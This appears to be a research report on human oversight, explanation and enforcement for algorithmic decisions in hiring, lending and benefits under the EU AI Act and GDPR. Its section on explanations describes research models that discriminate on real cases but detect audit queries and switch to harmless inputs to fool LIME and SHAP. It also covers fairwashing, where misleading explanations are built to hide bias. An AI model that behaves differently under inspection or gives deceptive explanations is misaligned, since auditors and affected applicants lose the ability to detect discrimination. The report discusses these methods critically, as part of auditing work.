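Results from volunteers may not apply to professionals. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference. Professionals have more knowledge to help them challenge an output, but they also have deadlines to meet and employers to satisfy.

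### Green's critique

Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms (Green, 2021). He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong or biased. He also argues that the policies make flawed software seem safe, and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for the harm it causes by blaming the caseworker who failed to override it.

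Green also says that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). The caseworker with 80 files a day could overturn at most 5% of the flags, but she would sign all of them.

He proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with *institutional oversight* in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Walter (2023) similarly recommended, for the AI Act, testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

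The evidence largely supports the demand for testing. Oversight worked at the Pennsylvania hotline and for 10% of the judges but failed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, and few people could have predicted these results from a written policy.

It is hard to measure how well reviewers catch errors because organisations often don't know which outputs were wrong. A lender, for example, can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. For fairness, people may not even agree on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that these problems make it hard to prove that automation bias influenced a decision, and that expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now. An organisation can still test for some errors by adding files with known mistakes, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, to its reviewers' work and counting how many they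 catch. It can also add correct files and count how many the reviewers wrongly change.

*Better together* defends human oversight on wider grounds, counting accountability and empathy as parts of fairness alongside the absence of bias. A refused applicant may reasonably want someone to hear her story and answer for the decision, even if that person is less accurate than the software. This is a good argument for a review in which she takes part, but a much weaker one for having an employee she never meets silently approve her refusal.

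### Training, time and second reviewers

Training is the most common remedy, but it has limits. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received unaltered advice from a language model scored about 85%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73%. General training on AI is therefore not enough. Training on the particular model's known mistakes might work better. The interviewees in the Joint Research Centre's study also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

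More time lets reviewers gather facts that the software lacks, but it may help only modestly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, harmful switches were about as common without time pressure. Rotation might also help, because reviewers who regularly decide cases without software would keep their skills and might be less inclined to assume that it is right. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it.

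The case for using several reviewers is stronger. Suppose the bank from the first example has two reviewers who each override 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and the bank changes an output only if both want to. If they judge independently, they correct 36 of the 100 wrong outputs (0.6 × 0.6) and spoil 9 of the 900 right ones (0.1 × 0.1). Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.7%, whereas one reviewer lowered it to 87%. The second reviewer needs to see only the 150 outputs that the first wants to change, but must not know what the first decided.

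But this rule leaves 24 applicants with a wrong result that a single reviewer would have corrected. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but two people who share a prejudice will often agree on the same unfair override.

Groups that combine people and AI can help for the same reason. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and machines made different kinds of errors that partly cancelled out. An employer could similarly have recruiters and software rank candidates separately and then combine the rankings, but it would still have to check the result for bias.

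Even a careful reviewer cannot detect every kind of discrimination from individual files. If the software refuses 22% of women and 18% of men with similar finances, each refusal may look reasonable, and the difference shows only in the totals. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions, after human intervention, as well as testing the software. They also want organisations to review overrides and tell staff whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for an integrated system that addresses human and AI biases.

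Such a system can detect problems that both software tests and reviews of individual files would miss. For instance, a bank may find that its software treats men and women equally but that its staff overturn the software's refusals twice as often for men as for women. It can then examine those overrides and correct the practice without deciding whether any one employee was biased.

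## Do explanations help people detect discrimination?

Explanations are most likely to reveal discrimination when a model openly uses a protected characteristic such as sex. They mostly fail when the model discriminates through a proxy such as a postcode, and a dishonest company can design explanations that hide discrimination. In experiments, explanations changed how fair people thought a model was but did not help them tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. These limits weaken a common assumption among researchers, policymakers and activists that explanations will let applicants, reviewers and auditors see that a decision was discriminatory. The assumption links the three legal requirements, because it makes explanation a tool for enforcing equal treatment and overseeing the software.

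### One applicant's explanation and the group pattern

Suppose a bank deducts 30 points from the score of every applicant who lives in a certain postcode, because borrowers there have defaulted more often. As a result, the bank refuses one in five applicants there a loan they would otherwise have got.

| | Ethnic minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Live in the postcode | 600 (60%) | 900 (10%) |
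| Lose a loan because of the deduction | 120 (12%) | 180 (2%) |

A minority applicant who is refused a loan learns that her postcode lowered her score. A neighbour from the majority with the same finances gets exactly the same explanation. Neither explanation mentions ethnic origin, because the model has no such input. Yet minority applicants lose a loan because of the postcode deduction at six times the rate of other applicants, a disparity visible only in the totals. Talking to other refused applicants might even reassure her, since 180 of the 300 people who lost a loan because of the deduction belong to the majority.

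A counterfactual explanation could tell her even less, because it might mention only her income.

One explanation can be enough to reveal discrimination if the model uses the protected characteristic itself. If a lender deducts points for being a man, as Svea Ekonomi in effect did in Finland, a faithful attribution of a man's score will list his sex among the reasons.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

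LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial applicants, who often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can exploit this to hide discrimination. The researchers built models that decided real cases purely by race or sex but switched to a harmless input when a case looked artificial.

LIME ranked a harmless input first in every test case in two American crime datasets, and in 91% of the cases in a set of German loan applications. In the German data, that input was the size of the repayments relative to income, so an applicant whom the model had refused purely because of their sex would have read that their repayments were too high.

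SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. With one harmless input as a decoy, the disguise pushed race or sex out of first place in SHAP's ranking in 84% to 100% of cases. With two decoys, it succeeded in only 67% of cases in one of the two datasets tested and 71% in the other. The models built to fool SHAP also reproduced the intended discrimination in only 75% to 91% of real cases. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor gains something by using both.

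A company can also leave its model alone and publish a misleading explanation of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They adapted the search behind CORELS, the program that finds short lists of if-then rules, so that it minimises

(1 − β) × share of cases where the list and the model disagree + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

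Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A larger β produces lists that look fairer but match the model less well. The program generates many lists, and the company can publish whichever suits it best.

One of their models used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and its rates of predicting high incomes for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The chosen rule list agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but showed a gap of only 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, the rule list agreed in 74.8% of cases and showed a gap between racial groups of 8 points instead of 17. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, the program also found a rule list that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

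Agreement of 90.8% still leaves plenty of room to hide discrimination. If a third of the people are women, a list can narrow the gap by 7.2 points by changing the result for 7.2% of the women, or only 2.4% of everyone.

A company that published such a list as the explanation of a decision would break the Court of Justice's requirement that it explain the procedure it "actually applied". But an applicant sees only that the listed rule fits her own refusal, so she has no reason to doubt it.

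Later work suggests that auditors will also struggle to detect the deception. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading explanations built for one group of people also worked for people outside it, and even for other models. They concluded that detection "will be difficult in practice" and proposed measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all the explanations that closely match a model. The wider the range, the more freedom a company has to choose an explanation that understates the unfairness. For example, if explanations that agree with the model 90% of the time show gaps of anywhere from 2 to 15 points, the company can present one that shows 2. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attacks on LIME and SHAP.

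An auditor can avoid much of the problem by looking at decisions instead of explanations. The disguised models that Slack and colleagues built still discriminated against real people, so counting the decisions about those people by race or sex would have exposed the discrimination.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, even if nobody is cheating. The main reason is that an auditor cannot tell from a model's inputs and outputs what role a protected characteristic plays without also making assumptions about cause and effect. In the postcode example, the auditor would need to know why people in that postcode default more often.

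### What people do with an honest explanation

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. Eight recommendations were correct, and the other six followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

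One group of participants saw no explanation. A second saw LIME highlight job-related words, such as "research", and a third saw it highlight words associated with gender, such as "husband". The explanations came from two models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all participants saw the same recommendations.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
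|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness of the AI, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants took a professor for a teacher | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Participants thought the AI much less fair when they saw gendered words, and those who thought it less fair overrode it more often. Those who gave it the lowest fairness rating rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. But they rejected right and wrong recommendations alike. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, Gallaga puts the increase in overrides at 4.5 percentage points and notes that the extra overrides were no more accurate.

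The gendered words did halve one of the gaps between women and men, because participants mistook fewer female professors, and somewhat more male professors, for teachers. They were correcting for a stereotype in general and did not identify the cases in which the AI was wrong.

The result for explanations that used job-related words is more worrying, because most developers remove sex from their models. These explanations were accurate, and participants found them fairly reassuring. But the recommendations were just as biased, and participants' own decisions were more unequal than with no explanation.

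In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 online participants to judge whether borrowers would repay on time. Participants had advice from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some saw a model that used the borrower's sex, while others saw one that used the borrower's university as a proxy and counted attendance at a women's college against the borrower.

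Explanations helped participants notice the unfairness when the model used applicants' sex, but not when it used their university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who saw only the model's predictions. Some adopted the model's bias, such as one who wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's in every version of the experiment.

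People who noticed sex discrimination went along with it, which is odd because the participants who saw gendered words in the first experiment resisted. This may be because sex was only one of six facts in the loan explanations, next to sensible ones such as the size of the loan, so a reviewer could disapprove of the use of sex and still find the other reasons convincing.

Both experiments used laypeople, and the researchers designed the models' biases. Loan officers may know more about postcodes and colleges, but they would face a harder task because a real model can have dozens of weak proxies instead of one strong one.

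### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Explanations can also be less faithful for one gender than the other, leaving people who get the less faithful ones with less chance of finding a mistake. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, compared explanations of male and female texts, using six attribution methods and five language models. Many of the texts were pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". To measure faithfulness, they removed the words marked as important in an explanation and checked how far the model's confidence fell. They also measured how simple and stable the explanations were.

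Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes, and 54.8% showed one of at least 0.2 standard deviations. Differences were that large in 59% of the SHAP comparisons and 57% of the LIME comparisons. The differences persisted when the researchers trained two models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentences, so biased training data cannot be the only cause.

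These figures probably overstate the problem in lending. In two of the four datasets, the model's task was to identify gender, so gendered words mattered far more than they would in a loan application. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is also small, and the sex that got the better explanation varied with the measure and the model. On reoffending records, where sex mattered less, two standard measures of faithfulness still differed significantly between the sexes in 63% of runs. The models were small and old by current standards, and the largest often showed fewer differences.

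*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations written by language models. It traces differences between groups in how faithful the explanations are to particular input values. The model makes the same errors for everyone with those values, but the values are more common in some groups. If a model tends to misdescribe irregular income, for example, its explanations will be worse for any group with more casual workers. The tone of the explanations and the facts they covered also varied, mainly with whether the model was given the person's protected characteristic and what it was.

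*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to the model's inner workings. The tester asks the model to justify a refusal and then an approval of the same application, and measures how much the two explanations differ. If they differ much less for one group, that group's explanations are less closely tied to the decision. The test is rough, because two very different explanations can both be untrue.

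### Adding group statistics

The best reply to this is that explanations were never meant to work alone. In the loan experiment, Goyal and colleagues later told participants that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also showed some participants which colleges had mostly female students. Among participants who had explanations and saw the model that used universities, this information led more people to recognise the unfairness and led them to approve more women.

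But showing explanations and statistics together did not produce fairer decisions than showing neither. The statistics mainly undid the harm the explanations had done. One participant was unpersuaded, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

A newer experiment seems more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 laypeople made parole decisions about invented Black and white candidates, with the same records in both groups. In one condition, a chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was against each group. The average gap between a participant's denial rates for the two groups fell from 27.1 percentage points without AI to 14.4 with the chart.

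The number of decisions probably explains this fall. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers counted each participant's gap as positive whichever group it favoured, so chance differences could not cancel out. Someone who decided on four Black and four white candidates by tossing a coin would show a gap of 27.3 points on average without any prejudice, and the gap would shrink with more tosses.

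| | Decisions per participant | Gap in the experiment | Average gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions did not matter. The close match in the table suggests that they did matter, so the experiment is not good evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

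Group statistics are more useful to an auditor, who can see all the decisions, than to a reviewer with one file. In the postcode example, the auditor would first find that the bank refuses minority applicants more often. Averaging the SHAP values by group would then point to the postcode as the cause. The deduction averages 4.5 points across all 10,000 applicants, so the postcode's SHAP value would average −13.5 points for minority applicants and +1.5 for everyone else. To confirm this without relying on SHAP, the auditor could remove the deduction, rerun every application and count the 120 and 180 people who would now get a loan.

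Explanations can reveal discrimination that statistics miss. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both are approved, although the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. The approval rates look equal, but the next applicant from that person's group may be refused for having slightly more debt.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
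|---|---|---|
| One applicant's explanation | Wrong data, or open use of a protected characteristic, if the explanation is faithful | How other groups fare |
| Decisions counted by group | A disadvantage, even if it works through a proxy or the company has disguised its model | Which input causes it, or much at all if a group has few applicants |
| An auditor's access to the model and real applications | Which input causes the disadvantage, and how many decisions would change without it | Whether the bank can justify the input, or whether it handed over the model it really uses |

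## How is compliance checked and enforced?

A company that develops software for hiring, lending, benefits or exams checks its own compliance with the AI Act, and no outside body has to test the software before sale. Authorities can later demand the company's records, order changes and impose fines, and affected people can complain or sue. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so sanctions so far have come from older laws, mainly the GDPR.

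### A hiring program before it goes on sale

Suppose a software company begins selling a new CV-ranking program in 2028. One customer is a private logistics firm and another is a city government.

During development, the company must run a *risk management* process, in which it identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the program against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act lets the company choose both the metrics and the thresholds. For example, the company might decide that the share of women the program shortlists may be at most four percentage points below the share of men. If its tests show 17% for women and 20% for men, the program passes.

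The company must also write *technical documentation*, which holds most of the evidence on the three requirements:

- On explainability, it describes the program's logic, what the program optimises for and why the developers made their main design choices.
- On fairness, it describes the training data, the accuracy for particular groups and the tests for discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports.
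- On oversight, it assesses which measures the people using the program will need, including help with interpreting its output.

Small and medium-sized companies may provide this documentation in simplified form, and in July 2026 the European Union extended that option to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

Next, the company carries out a *conformity assessment*, in which it verifies its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that it developed the program as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program in a public EU database. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. In July 2026, the European Union added to the Act an official list of what such assessors may examine, which has no separate entry for hiring, credit or benefits.

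### What the employer must record

Article 27 requires the city government to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before it first uses the program. The logistics firm is exempt because private companies must carry out an assessment only when they provide public services or use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private bank must therefore carry one out for the software that scores its borrowers, but not for the software that ranks its job applicants.

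In its assessment, the city must describe how and how often it will use the program, whom this will affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The city sends the results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the AI Act, but needs no approval. It completes the assessment before first using the program, so the assessment records its plans for oversight but not whether recruiters later catch mistakes.

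Both employers will probably also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and the city can now reuse parts of its assessment. The logistics firm doesn't have to publish its own.

The program must log its operation automatically, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. They can help an investigator reconstruct a ranking. A discrimination case can easily start after those six months, so a rejected candidate should ask the employer early to preserve the logs.

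The provider must monitor the program after selling it. Suppose it shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women in real use. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex would shortlist 20 men and 15 women, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. The same gap across 50 such employers would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Only the provider can combine the figures, and only if its customers record applicants' sex and pass on the totals. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

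| Record | Written by | Authorities | Employer | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including risk management | Provider | On request | No right to it | No right to it |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the EU database |
| Rights impact assessment | City | Receive the results | City has it | Summary in the EU database |
| Logs | Program | On request | If it controls them | Own data, through the GDPR |
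| Monitoring data | Provider | On request | No right to them | No right to them |

The candidate can thus read the manual but not the fairness tests behind it, unless the provider includes their results in the manual.

### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are too general to test directly, so the EU is relying on *harmonised standards* to supply the detail. Recognised standards organisations write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published its reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume its product meets the law unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *draft standardisation request for the AI Act* notes that the presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers. The presumption also gives an employer no defence under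 equality law.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. They are late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the position on 10 July:

| Standard | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved in the final vote, with publication expected that summer |
| Risk management, logging, cybersecurity | In public consultation |
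| Bias, data quality and governance | With the Commission, with public consultation expected in September |

The standard that matters most for discrimination was therefore among the furthest behind. After the consultation, it must still pass a final vote and the Commission's review.

The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. It also rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for the planned quality management standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 defines "risk" differently from the AI Act. If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own *common specifications*, but as of February 2026 it had no plans to.

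Even well-drafted standards may not fully cover these legal requirements. Under the Commission's checklist, standards should contain reproducible tests and set requirements for the product itself, not for a company's competence or resources. Accuracy fits these criteria well, but indirect discrimination fits them badly because judges decide case by case which groups to compare and what justifies a difference. Human oversight fits them only in part, since a product standard of this kind can require an override button but can't limit a caseworker to 25 files a day.

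### Should private bodies write these rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that companies dominate JTC 21 and that outsiders cannot see who is drafting rules that affect fundamental rights. It raises the lack of published minutes and participant lists in its questions in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations, publish the working documents and make consultants name their clients.

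The legal argument for public access to the standards committee's drafts and minutes rests on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts and minutes. It added that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge it said the committee needs.

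The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint because the results are on a platform that requires a login, "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and a headcount does not show who does the drafting. The Commission holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent.

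CEN and CENELEC defended their process in an annex to that reply. Their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body before the final vote. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, for example through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Public comment is a safeguard, but it comes after the committee has made its main choices, such as which fairness metric to use.

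In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and participant lists. She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). Two days later, she nevertheless called for more openness in how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though her requests are not binding.

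### Who can act on a complaint

Suppose the logistics firm rejects a woman who suspects that the program marked her down for a career break. The firm must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, so she should at least know about the program. She has four places to go:

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Demand records, order corrections, take the program off the market, fine | Need not decide her individual case |
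| Data protection authority | Order the firm to explain or reconsider the decision, fine | Covers only the use of personal data |
| Equality body | Advise her, obtain AI Act records, support or bring a court case | In many countries, cannot issue binding decisions |
| Court | Award compensation | She must first establish facts that suggest discrimination |

To help equality bodies gather evidence, Article 77 lets them obtain any record kept under the AI Act that they need for their work, such as the provider's tests for discriminatory effects. They could previously ask the company directly, but in July 2026 the European Union routed these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must get the records from the company if necessary and "without undue delay". The authority has stronger powers than equality bodies, but it can delay a discrimination case if it is slow or understaffed.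 Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

If the same company developed both the program and the general-purpose AI model behind it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than the national authority, supervises the provider. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must answer within four months. The logistics firm would stay under national supervision.

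The AI Act gives the woman no right to compensation, but the GDPR does, including for distress, if she proves that the breach harmed her. Equality law also requires effective compensation. National law may cap compensation for sex discrimination in recruitment only for applicants who would not have got the job even without the discrimination.

### Fines and two decisions

| Breach | Maximum fine |
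|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited practices, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act: most duties of providers, and deployers' duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| GDPR: people's rights, including Articles 15 and 22 | €20 million or 4% |
| GDPR: organisational duties, such as impact assessments | €10 million or 2% |

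The higher figure normally applies. Under the AI Act, however, the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies and, except for prohibited practices, to small mid-caps. A provider with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €300,000 for selling a CV program without proper bias tests. The Act's list of finable duties omits Articles 27 and 86, so national law determines what happens to a city that skips its impact assessment or an employer that refuses an explanation. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them.

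In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked. The largest sanction is the 2026 Dutch fine of almost €825 million on Uber for suspending and removing drivers without human intervention. That is about 41 times the fixed limit of €20 million, so a fine of that size is possible only under the percentage limit.

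In both cases, the authority could establish the breach by showing that the company had given people poor explanations or made decisions without human involvement. It did not have to prove that a model was inaccurate or biased. Such proof requires data and technical staff, so the fines are little evidence of how well authorities would enforce the AI Act's rules on bias.

### Is self-assessment enough?

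Self-assessment has the advantage that the provider knows the program best and can retest it after every update, whereas an outside certificate might be out of date within months. The AI Act's preamble also justifies limiting outside assessment at first on the grounds that certifiers' experience is in product safety. Few of them know how to judge a hiring program's effect on women.

The provider chooses the metric, sets the threshold and keeps the results, and it earns money only if the program passes. Amsterdam chose a metric for its welfare model that showed less than half as much bias against non-Dutch applicants as another metric did. Both figures became public only because journalists tested the model.

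Other outside tests have found problems that companies had not reported. Global Witness found the gap between men and women in Facebook's job advertisements by buying advertisements, without access to the algorithm. But when the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had its exam software's records independently analysed, the analysis found no racial bias.

Compulsory audits are not enough either. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission yearly independent bias audits of it and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The AI Act's exemption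 for listed systems that pose no significant risk relies on a similar judgement by the provider, though the provider must register the system.

An outside test before sale would also miss much of what matters. Amsterdam's corrected model did well in internal tests, but its bias reversed when the city tried it on new applicants. Explanations and oversight also depend on what the employer tells candidates and how much time its recruiters have. The case is stronger for outside tests of software in use, with real decisions counted by group. Under the Act, an equality body can already ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documentation is not enough to show whether a program discriminates.
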